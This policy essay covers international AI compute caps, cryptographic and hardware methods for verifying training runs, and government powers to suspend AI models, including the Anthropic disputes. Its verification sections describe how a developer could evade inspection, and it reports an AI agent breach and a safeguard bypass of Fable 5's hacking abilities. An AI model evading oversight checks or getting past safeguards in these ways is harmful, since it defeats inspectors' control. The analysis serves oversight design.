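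Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse the controls, but reply that without a treaty, between one and ten people might control the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. That is a strong argument against doing nothing, but it doesn't justify giving two governments these powers over everyone else if a council with more members could enforce the same limits. Their draft treaty allows for more members, but they prefer a small council because it can act quickly.

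### Restrictions on research

A compute cap weakens as algorithms improve, so the draft also restricts research on better ways to train general-purpose models, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and advances in AI chips. Officials would classify this research as either controlled or prohibited. They would monitor controlled research, and countries could not fund, publish or teach prohibited research. A university student who found a more efficient training method might break the law without using any covered chips.

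Each country would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials would interview scientists, track where former AI researchers work, and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

The objection to restricting algorithm research is that the state would be policing thought and speech. Officials can count chips, but a new algorithm may begin as a few lines on a whiteboard. To find out whether someone is developing one, they have to read drafts, question colleagues or watch what people do after changing jobs. The boundary between banned and permitted research is also vague, because a method that makes medical models cheaper to train may do the same for general ones. Researchers who fear prosecution would stay well away from that boundary and abandon some work that would have made AI safer.

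Scher and colleagues call restrictions on AI research "normally a bad idea" and hope to keep them narrow. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom only hundreds may be critical to frontier work. Watching 5,000 people is feasible, but enforcers would have to watch a much larger group if progress came from small experiments instead of giant training runs. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge.

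US controls on encryption, one of the cited precedents, are discouraging. The United States controlled strong encryption software as a munition until 1996. By then the encryption program PGP had spread around the world, its author had published the source code as a book, and a federal judge had ruled that source code is protected speech. Nuclear secrecy lasted longer, but the scarcity of bomb material helped. AI controls would rely on the scarcity of chips in the same way, and better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips needed.

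### Whether early limits are less intrusive

Scher and colleagues mainly reply that restricting several thousand researchers now would spare everybody else from surveillance, a version of the argument for acting early. At threefold progress a year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall below one H100 within three years, and they say that monitoring home computers would be morally undesirable even if it worked.

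They also argue that governments should act before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run. Until then, inspectors only need to know whether chips are training something new. Once such a model exists, inspectors must also check how people use it, which means looking at prompts and answers. The draft relies on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research very much.

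That judgement may already be out of date. 80,000 Hours reports growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as early as 2027. The agents behind the Hugging Face breach also ran on models that OpenAI had already trained, so a ban on further training would not have stopped them. If existing models are dangerous to run, a treaty now needs the more invasive checks that its drafters hoped to avoid.

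A higher cap would make enforcement considerably less intrusive. The table shows how many hidden H100s would be needed to break a cap within a year at the draft's assumed speed.

| Cap | Hidden chips needed | Power used by the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | About 3,200 | 2.2 megawatts |
| 10^25 operations | About 320 | 220 kilowatts |
| 10^24 operations | About 32 | 22 kilowatts |

With a cap of 10^26, inspectors could ignore universities and concentrate on sites that agencies have some chance of finding. The length of the pause matters too. If research cut the number of chips needed by a factor of three each year, work that took 3,200 chips at the start would take about 1,100 after one year and 120 after three. A pause of about a year could therefore work without a research ban, but a pause of decades would need one.

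Wiblin of 80,000 Hours wants at least a slowdown while models are near human level, to give companies time to test them and improve their alignment methods. A high cap for a limited period might provide that. Scher and colleagues think that even five years might be too short, and that nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous. Someone who shares both beliefs has good reason to accept the lower cap and the research ban, but neither is necessary if the main goal is time for testing.

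### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

China and the United States have so far agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments announced this after President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one keeps the ordinary term.

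The White House gave no starting date for the US-China channel on AI incidents and did not explain which incidents would count or what each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, expects one trigger to be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. He points out that both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour rule would require this of American companies.

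By 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was describing the dialogue as under way. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. He also mentioned direct warnings about serious incidents, but none of these measures limits training or allows inspections.

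Scher and colleagues outline a gradual route to their treaty in which secure communication channels come early. Giving notice of very large training runs would be a natural next step and would reveal little about each side. Caps and inspections come later, after joint tests of the verification methods.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. China is near enough to the American frontier to believe it can catch up, which makes a freeze unattractive to Beijing. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that the dialogue came in a package with tariff cuts, and the trade truce behind that package runs only until January. Wiblin thinks stricter export controls would strengthen the American position if Washington ever sought an AI treaty.

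## Proving compliance without handing over secrets

Under the MIRI draft, foreign inspectors could read a company's code and training data before approving a large run. Few companies or governments would welcome that, so researchers are looking for ways to answer an inspector's question without revealing anything else. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) call this aim structured transparency in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*. A system achieves it by enforcing rules set in advance about who may know what, when they may know it, and how they may use it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which lets a guard check that a bag is safe without learning what else is in it.

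### The five parts

Ordinary documents make narrow answers hard to give. Anyone who receives a copy can use it for other purposes. Documents also bundle facts, so a driver who shows a licence to prove their age also reveals their address. A trusted third party could inspect the document and report back, but then somebody has to watch the third party. Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts and illustrate them with a letter.

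| Part | What it ensures | In a letter | In a check on a training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The envelope hides the text from the postal service | A sealed computer examines the model, and the inspector never sees it |
| Output privacy | The recipient cannot deduce more than the answer | The writer leaves out private details | The inspector learns that the run was under the cap, but not its exact size |
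| Input verification | The information comes from the claimed source | The writer signs it | The records match the chips that did the training |
| Output verification | The processing happened as agreed | An unbroken wax seal shows that nobody altered the letter | The agreed program ran without changes |
| Flow governance | Only the agreed people can change the arrangement | The letter travels in a safe that only the recipient can open | No one can add a question alone |

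### A run under a cap

Suppose a law caps training at 10^26 operations. A developer trains a model on 16,000 H100s for 90 days. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, that comes to about 5 × 10^25 operations, or half the cap. The developer wants to prove this without revealing its weights or data.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a method that relies on hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from files. Changing anything in a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the hash or make a different file with the same hash. By handing over a hash, the developer commits itself to the file without showing it.

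1. Before training, the developer gives the inspector a hash of its settings, the order of its training data, and a short "seed" number that generates the model's random starting weights.
2. During training, the developer saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, every 13 minutes and sends the inspector its hash. This divides the run into 10,000 segments. The chips also pause at random moments to record a hash of the weights in their memory.
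3. After the run, the two sides draw 300 segments at random.
4. The developer loads the checkpoints and data for those segments into a "trusted cluster", a group of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster checks the files against the hashes, repeats the training in each segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. It allows for small differences, because hardware noise makes even honest repetitions diverge slightly.
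5. The cluster calculates the total number of operations and tells the inspector only whether the records passed and whether the total was below the cap.
6. The inspector examines a random sample of the developer's chips. The developer must show that every hash recorded on them belongs to a declared run.

The developer must commit to its records before it learns which segments the inspector will check. Otherwise, it could prepare honest records for those segments and invent the rest. *OVIG* (2026), a similar scheme, therefore selects the segments using public random numbers generated only after the developer has committed to its records.

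### What 300 checks can find

If a share s of the segments is false, an inspector who makes k random checks has a 1 − (1 − s)^k chance of finding at least one false segment. With 300 checks, the inspector catches the developer about 95 per cent of the time if 1 per cent of the segments are false, but 26 per cent of the time if only 0.1 per cent are.

The 300 segments make up 3 per cent of the run. A trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would take about six weeks to repeat them and would cost about $2 million to rent, compared with $70 million for the full run. Shorter segments would reduce the work, but the developer would have to store more checkpoints, each of which may take up terabytes.

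Random checks catch some ways of breaking the cap better than others. If a developer did three times as much training as it declared in every segment, the first check would expose it. If it trained a model for months and then presented it as the untrained starting point, the inspector would find that the starting weights did not come from the seed. The hardest cheat to catch is cutting a long stretch out of the record and claiming that one checkpoint led directly to a much later one. Only one segment in 10,000 would then be false, and 300 random checks would have a 3 per cent chance of finding it. The trusted cluster should therefore also measure the change between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints, which requires no retraining, and repeat the segments with unusually large jumps.

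*SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) tested random re-running on 2,700 training runs, some deliberately falsified. Statistical tests could not distinguish honest runs from invented ones that reused genuine statistics, but re-running segments could. Depending on the type of model, the whole system wrongly rejected between 0 and 4.4 per cent of honest runs. At the higher rate, a company that submitted 25 honest runs a year could expect about one false alarm, so a failed check should lead to further checks before any penalty.

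These models had at most 500,000 parameters, while frontier models may have a trillion or more. Earlier research has also shown that faking records that pass such checks can take less computation than honest training. Shavit acknowledges that nobody has a provably secure method. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2025 that partial re-running was one to five years away.

### What the checks miss

These checks cover only training that the developer has declared. If the developer runs a second project on chips missing from the register, every segment of the declared project will still pass. Finding those chips requires satellites, informants and intelligence agencies. Many older chips also lack the security features that the recording requires. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run.

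Another gap has grown since Shavit wrote, because developers now use reinforcement learning heavily. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts at a task, so the data doesn't exist until training is under way and the developer can't commit to it in advance. The developer can still save and hash the data as training produces it.

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would have to examine each year for a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden training run within 30 days of its end.

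| Size of forbidden run | Checks a year among 100,000 chips | Checks a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^23 operations | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 10^25 operations | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 operations | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures apply to runs at least twice as large as the one listed, so a government that wants to enforce a cap strictly would have to inspect as if the cap were half as high. Shavit estimates that about 230 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency has, could watch for runs of 10^25 operations worldwide. Detecting runs of GPT-3's size, in the first row, would take about 400 times as many checks as detecting those in the last row. Having to do so many more checks gives smaller developers some protection, which they would lose if chips could reliably report their own records over the internet.

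### Tools and their costs

Secure enclaves are the most mature alternative to a specially built trusted cluster. An enclave is a protected area of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory, so even the computer's owner cannot read it. The chip also signs a hash of the software it is running, a process called attestation, which lets outsiders check the program before they send it secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss of speed below 5 per cent, but that is a 2023 figure from Nvidia, which makes the chips. Anthropic has reason to use similar technology to protect its model weights and its users' data, so some of the necessary hardware may spread without regulation.

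Enclaves still require users to trust that the cloud company and the chipmaker will not collude. Shavit warns that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, so his plan includes inspections for tampering. An enclave may be secure enough for a company's dealings with its regulator but not for a treaty between the United States and China.

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a specified calculation produced a given result without revealing the private inputs, and it relies on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that anyone can check such a proof in milliseconds to seconds, but that producing it takes a lot of computation. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a machine needed 17 to 31 seconds to prove each training step, even though the training changed only a small add-on to a model. If each step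 covers 2,048 tokens, or word fragments, one such machine would need about 260 years for a trillion tokens, even at the faster rate. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) gives figures for models of up to 13 billion parameters, but they are sums of measurements of separate operations on artificial data, and it does not prove a complete training run.

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a joint result without revealing their own data. Three companies could use it to find their combined computing power. Each splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and gives one to each of the others. Every company then adds the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. These sums add up to the total, and nobody learns another company's figure unless two of them cheat together. This works well for totals, but running an AI model takes billions of multiplications,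 and the computers have to exchange messages constantly. *PUMA* (Dong et al., 2023) reports that a model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes to produce one token this way.

The most ambitious idea is to attach an independent monitor to the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a "guarantee processor" that sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. It could certify how much training the chip had done, or stop the chip at a set limit. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes making the design open source so that rival governments could examine it. Stronger versions would take longer to deploy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* predicts that determined states will be able to get around both on-chip and off-chip devices until engineers make substantial progress.

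### Trials with real evaluators

The non-profit OpenMined has tested enclaves with government AI safety institutes, but to evaluate finished models rather than to check a training cap. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a 2024 trial with Anthropic and the UK institute. Anthropic supplied GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own, and the institute supplied five rows of a public biology dataset. Both sides reviewed and approved the code, and the enclave then ran the test and shut down. The process took 28 minutes. The computers needed 71 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

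The first trials with real secrets took place in August 2026. The auditing non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute each tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unpublished prompts. AVERI used prompts on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, from a reserve set made by MLCommons, an industry body that makes benchmarks. The evaluators wanted to hide their prompts because a developer that sees them could train its model to pass.

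Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the weights. The technical paper, *Double Blind Evals*, is more cautious. The plan was to let each side inspect the other's code, hiding only functions that cannot send data out. Google found it too difficult to rewrite its software for this, so AVERI accepted the risk of not inspecting all the code. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent.

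The trials show that a company and a government institute can agree on such a test and run it, but they provide little evidence that the method would stop a company determined to cheat. The model was small enough to run on a single H100, the paper gives no test scores, and half of its 30 authors work at Google. Larger models need many connected chips, and the timing of messages between those chips might reveal secrets.

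### Changing the question

In the training example, the trusted cluster checks whether the total is below 10^26. It can also use the same records to check many other things. Shavit lists several, including what kind of data the developer used, how much of the training was reinforcement learning, and how well the model performs on chosen tests. OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes how OpenMined worked with the research group EleutherAI to let outsiders query a private training dataset.

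These are reasonable safety questions, but an official could just as easily have the program search the data for articles from a banned newspaper, or count how often the model criticizes the president. The hashes, chips and cluster could stay the same, and the answer would still be a single yes or no. The official could punish the developer for what was in the data without ever seeing it.

Several answers that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. Twenty yes-or-no questions about whether a total is above or below some figure can identify one value among about a million. A system meant to reveal only compliance with a cap therefore needs to limit how many questions can be asked, as well as their subject.

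In OpenMined's trials, the enclave ran code only after both sides had approved it. This prevents an evaluator from secretly adding a question, but it also lets the developer veto any question it dislikes. A regulator cannot let a company choose its own test, but if the regulator alone approves the questions, privacy technology won't stop it from asking unlawful ones.

Control of the signing keys raises the same problem. A guarantee processor's behavior depends on its firmware, the basic software built into it, so whoever can sign new firmware could turn a device that reports on training into one that blocks it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. The signing keys could likewise be divided among several parties, so that no agency or manufacturer could change the firmware alone.

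Privacy also does not make a rule fair. Trask and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that their tools are morally neutral and asked for whom an "ideal" flow of information is ideal. A government could use these tools to prove that nobody had trained a model in a minority's language. Better privacy might make a bad rule easier to pass, because opponents could no longer object that inspectors would read everyone's files.

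### Making a change visible

Attestation offers some protection, because a changed program has a different hash. If the law specifies the approved hash, a developer can refuse to load its data into a program with any other hash. The hash alone does not show what the program does, so the government should also publish the source code and build the program so that others can reproduce it exactly. Anyone can then compile the code and compare hashes, so a single honest outsider can expose a substitution. The 2026 trials did not fully achieve this, because outsiders could not reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly.

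If a program reads its instructions from a separate file, those instructions can change without changing the program's hash. For example, a general tool for searching training data would have the same hash whether it searched for nerve agent recipes or the names of dissidents. The approved hash must therefore also cover the search terms, thresholds and test questions.

The system should also record every request in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed, including who made the request and which program ran. The 2024 trial gave both sides such a record. If courts, legislators and rival developers hold copies too, an agency cannot hide a new kind of request by pressuring one company to keep quiet. A waiting period before a new program runs would give them time to object.

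If inspectors publish everything, cheats can study the tests. Shavit recommends that inspectors keep some methods secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does. But inspectors could also hide an improper question in a secret test. They could publish a hash of each secret test before using it, let a judge with technical advisers examine it, and release the full test after a year or two. Outsiders could then confirm that the inspectors had used the test the judge saw, but if the judge had missed an abuse, outsiders would learn of it only after the damage was done.

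## Testing whether safety powers can be turned to other ends

Published code and shared logs can expose a secret change in what inspectors look for. They help much less when officials openly use a safety power for another purpose and argue that the law allows it.

Mission creep of this kind usually begins with a vague standard. If a law lets officials act against any "risk to national security", they only have to show that the wording covers a new target, not that the target resembles earlier ones. Secrecy keeps outsiders from noticing that the meaning has changed. Emergency clauses let officials act first and explain later, and by the time a court looks at the case, the company may have lost its customers. A firm that sells to the government or needs export licences may obey an order it considers unlawful, because winning in court could lose it official goodwill and cost it more than complying,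 so judges may never see the worst uses of a power.

### Seven years of phone records

Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 2001, let the FBI obtain business records for terrorism investigations with an order from a secret court. The records had to be relevant to an authorized investigation, but in May 2006 the court accepted the government's argument that nearly all American phone records were relevant because analysts might find a terrorist's contacts among them. Phone companies then delivered records of calls, though not their content, to the National Security Agency every day.

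The court allowed analysts to search only for numbers they had good reason to link to terrorism. In 2009 the government admitted that it had been checking incoming records against a list of 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met that standard. Even in a permitted search, analysts could follow contacts through three steps, which would cover more than 420,000 numbers if everyone had 75 contacts.

The public learned of the programme in 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked one of the orders. No phone company had challenged one before then. In January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported that it had found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that section 215 had never authorized the programme, and Congress ended bulk collection that year. The replacement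 was narrower, but the National Security Agency still collected 434 million call records for 11 targets in 2018.

The official purpose during those years was still to find terrorists, but the word "relevant" had come to cover almost everybody, so a purpose limit would not have stopped the programme. Regular approval by judges did not stop it either, since they heard only the government's side and their reading of the law was secret. Publicity was more effective. According to Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models*, by a former official, the commercial damage from the leak eventually helped persuade the Obama administration to declassify much more about its surveillance.

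### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

Anthropic has supplied its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. Its terms for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California draws on emails and internal papers to reconstruct how those terms led to a dispute.

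In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous killing and surveillance, because it considered Claude too unreliable for the first and thought the law on the second had not caught up with AI. The Pentagon's position was also reasonable. Elected leaders and their appointees answer for military decisions, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not want a supplier to hold a veto over them. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch.

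Instead, on 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would treat Claude as a danger and declare the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps treat Claude as indispensable and use the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it without the restrictions.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred all military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even work unrelated to defence. The four-page memorandum justifying the designation is dated 2 March, three days after the announcement. Its author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, had negotiated with Anthropic. He warned that the company could disable or alter Claude during military operations, that the model might contain hidden biases or back doors, and that Anthropic wanted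 a say in operational decisions. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

Anthropic gave the California court evidence that it cannot view, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers then argued more narrowly that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model before delivering it. Any AI supplier could do that, and the lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other models. On 4 March, two days after writing the memorandum, Michael told Anthropic by email that the two sides were "very close" to a contract.

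### One dispute, two statutes

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. Judges reached opposite results.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose acts count as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Which acts | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
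| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, the cause was the contract dispute |
| Ruling | California court, 27 August: designation unlawful | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September: designation stands, by two votes to one |

The appeals court held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted that Anthropic's intentions were noble but considered only its actions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that officials could now designate any contractor that enforces terms they dislike, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The article adds that even a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying might qualify.

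The two courts also treated urgency differently. In April the Washington court had refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage the military's AI suppliers "during an active military conflict". The California court found no urgency that justified denying Anthropic a hearing first. The Pentagon had given its own offices 180 days to remove Claude, which suggests that it did not consider the risk of sabotage urgent.

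The evidence on retaliation supports parts of both rulings. Hegseth's ultimatum offered to spare Anthropic if it signed, which suggests that the contract mattered more than the company's opinions. But his announcement attacked its "rhetoric" and "ideology", and ordinary termination would have ended the contract without barring contractors from unrelated business with the company. Whichever motive was stronger, the Pentagon used a power meant to protect its computer systems as leverage in a negotiation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November.

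### How a letter removed two models

The second episode began on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a limited group. Both use the same model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 has safeguards meant to keep users from accessing those abilities.

On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is-informed" letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Commerce uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs an export licence for something the published rules leave unrestricted. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent them to chip exporters about particular customers, and that a public rule often follows. The June letter required a licence before any foreign person could use either model. This applied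 to foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter cited two legal grounds. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia.

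Commerce stretched these rules in two ways. It treated using a model over the internet as an export, although its own export bureau, BIS, had long advised that remote access was not one. It also turned a rule about a few hostile countries into a worldwide requirement, so a nurse in Canada needed a licence on the same terms as a Russian intelligence officer. Reddie (2026) says in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that BIS's authority over such access remains open to debate, and notes that the model itself never leaves American servers. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

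On 26 June, Lutnick let a list of trusted organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government.

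### What each side says, and what neither has shown

In his letter, Lutnick named foreign military intelligence as the danger, according to a Reuters report carried by Dawn. Officials gave journalists other reasons. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* relies largely on unnamed people on both sides, while Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's case on the record.

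| Question | Officials' account | Account of Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | Amazon and five other companies reached the full hacking abilities behind Fable 5 | It found a few minor flaws, already known, that other public models could also find |
| Did the company respond properly? | It brushed off the first warnings and lost officials' trust | Officials gave no details, demanded removal within 90 minutes, and never met a refusal to fix anything |
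| Was there any warning before release? | Officials had made clear that Fable 5 would be the first test of the new executive order on AI | The government tested Fable 5 and approved its release |

Outsiders cannot settle the technical dispute because neither the bypass nor the government's assessment of it is public. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. He said that CAISI, the government's testing centre, makes such assessments. He would not say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. Commerce has not explained what changed between 12 and 30 June. The models may have become safer, the government may have protected its own systems, or Anthropic may only have made promises that the government found sufficient.

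### Three readings of the June order

The order may have been a justified emergency measure. Anthropic had described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who thought a company that describes its product as a munition should expect to be taken at its word. An unnamed official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its defences, which might take a few weeks. The suspension lasted eighteen days, which is consistent with that explanation. If the bypass did open the model's full abilities, a short suspension was a small sacrifice to avoid attacks on hospitals or power companies.

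But the order was poorly suited to that danger. As written, it left the models available to American criminals, and it covered Mythos 5 even though only selected users had access. It also did not cover rival models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. Their view deserves weight, although some presumably wanted the product back for their own work.

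Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the episode as licensing without a statute. On this view, officials wanted Fable 5 off the market for everyone and knew that banning foreign users would achieve this. A later statement by Lutnick, quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, supports this reading. He described weeks of work to "analyze and approve" the model, as a licensing agency would. OpenAI also released its next model to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

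Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the executive order's voluntary review. In *License to model* (2026), HSF Kramer asks how voluntary that review can be after the June letter. A developer that has seen a competitor lose its best product overnight will probably submit its models for review, even though the order disclaims any mandatory licence.

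The third reading is that officials were punishing a company they disliked. The order came less than four months after the Pentagon dispute, and senior officials had publicly attacked Anthropic. However, the administration had held friendly talks with the company about Mythos in April, Commerce withdrew the order fairly quickly, and OpenAI faced restrictions too. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or extreme caution about security.

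The evidence best supports the second reading, which is compatible with either of the others. Officials can use an improvised licence out of fear, anger, or both. In the Pentagon case, a lawsuit forced the government to produce the memorandum, and Anthropic produced the emails that undercut it. In June, Anthropic negotiated and got its models back, and no court examined the government's reasons. That was sensible for a company losing customers every day, but it left the public unable to rule out the third reading.

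### Government by presidential order

*Presidential Regulation*, by the law professors Meyer and Sitaraman (2025), describes a broader change in how the American government controls industries. Presidents of both parties have increasingly used their powers over security, foreign affairs and emergencies to regulate companies directly, bypassing both Congress and the agencies. Biden, for example, used such powers to regulate AI developers.

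It appeals to presidents because Congress is often deadlocked and courts have become stricter with agencies while still deferring to presidents. A president also doesn't have to follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to give notice, take comments and defend their reasons in court. Meyer and Sitaraman conclude that the results are less transparent, less accountable and less stable than either legislation or ordinary agency rules. Biden's AI reporting duty, for example, was short-lived.

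Trump's February order to all agencies fits their description well. The June letter fits it less closely, because the Commerce Department issued it under powers from Congress, but Ramzanali and Lenhart still apply the term to it in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, including the provisions on judicial review, so Congress had given the department much of the freedom that Meyer and Sitaraman describe in presidents. Kessler confirmed that the letter also skipped the review by the State, Defense and Energy departments that export licence applications go through.

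### A test for new powers

These cases suggest six conditions for any power to stop or restrict an AI model.

| Condition | What the law should require | How the June order did |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose limit | Name the danger, and allow only measures aimed at it | Poorly: the stated danger was foreign spies, but every user lost access |
| Published reasons | State the legal ground and the main findings publicly | Failed: Commerce sent a private letter, without specifics according to Anthropic |
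| Evidence threshold | Show that the model adds serious danger beyond what others already offer | Unproven: no public standard or test result |
| Time limit | End automatically unless officials renew the order with new reasons | Doubtful: it lasted 18 days, but no end date is publicly known |
| Quick appeal | Let an independent judge hear both sides within days | Failed: the company negotiated with the department that had issued the order |
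| Equal treatment | Apply the same standard to every model with the same ability | Partly met: OpenAI faced limits, but by request and before release |

A workable law could let officials suspend a model for 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to fear serious harm. Within that time, government testers would have to reproduce the bypass and compare the result with what other public models can do. A judge would then hear both sides and could extend the suspension for up to 30 days. Under this law, Fable 5 would still have been suspended on the evening of 12 June. The suspension would have ended on 15 June if Anthropic's account is accurate. If the officials' account is accurate, a judge would have extended it, and critics would have had much less reason to suspect revenge.

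As with secret inspection tests, officials could publish the standard and the result but show the details of a bypass only to the judge, the company and cleared outside experts. The phone records programme shows why the company must take part. Judges reviewed the programme every few months, but nobody in the courtroom had the job of arguing against the government.

The conditions protect against different failures, so a law should not drop one in exchange for another. Section 215 had a purpose limit and needed regular renewal, but it did not require officials to give their reasons publicly. An evidence requirement does little if officials can meet it just by saying they have. The supply-chain law required Hegseth to find that milder measures were unavailable, and the Washington court accepted his finding because a case-by-case review of Claude's uses would have been slow and costly.

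### Whether a statute would have helped

The supply-chain cases are close to a natural experiment. The same officials designated the same company in the same week, and the wording of the statutes largely decided what they could lawfully do. The statute that required sabotage by an adversary stopped them, but the one that mentioned any person who might "otherwise manipulate" a product did not. A few words in a new statute can therefore determine whether it prevents abuse or authorizes it.

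If a statute had set clear criteria, the government might not have had to improvise in June. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that executives at other AI companies, who opposed regulation for years, also want formal rules instead of sudden orders. Ramzanali and Lenhart would go further and create an expert agency, because they see the June order as one more patch on laws that Congress wrote for other industries.

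A broad statute would have made the same action easier. The department proposed in the Sanders–Casar bill could disable a dangerous system outright, so a secretary who wanted Fable 5 shut down would not have needed a doubtful theory about exports, and the courts would have had fewer grounds to object.

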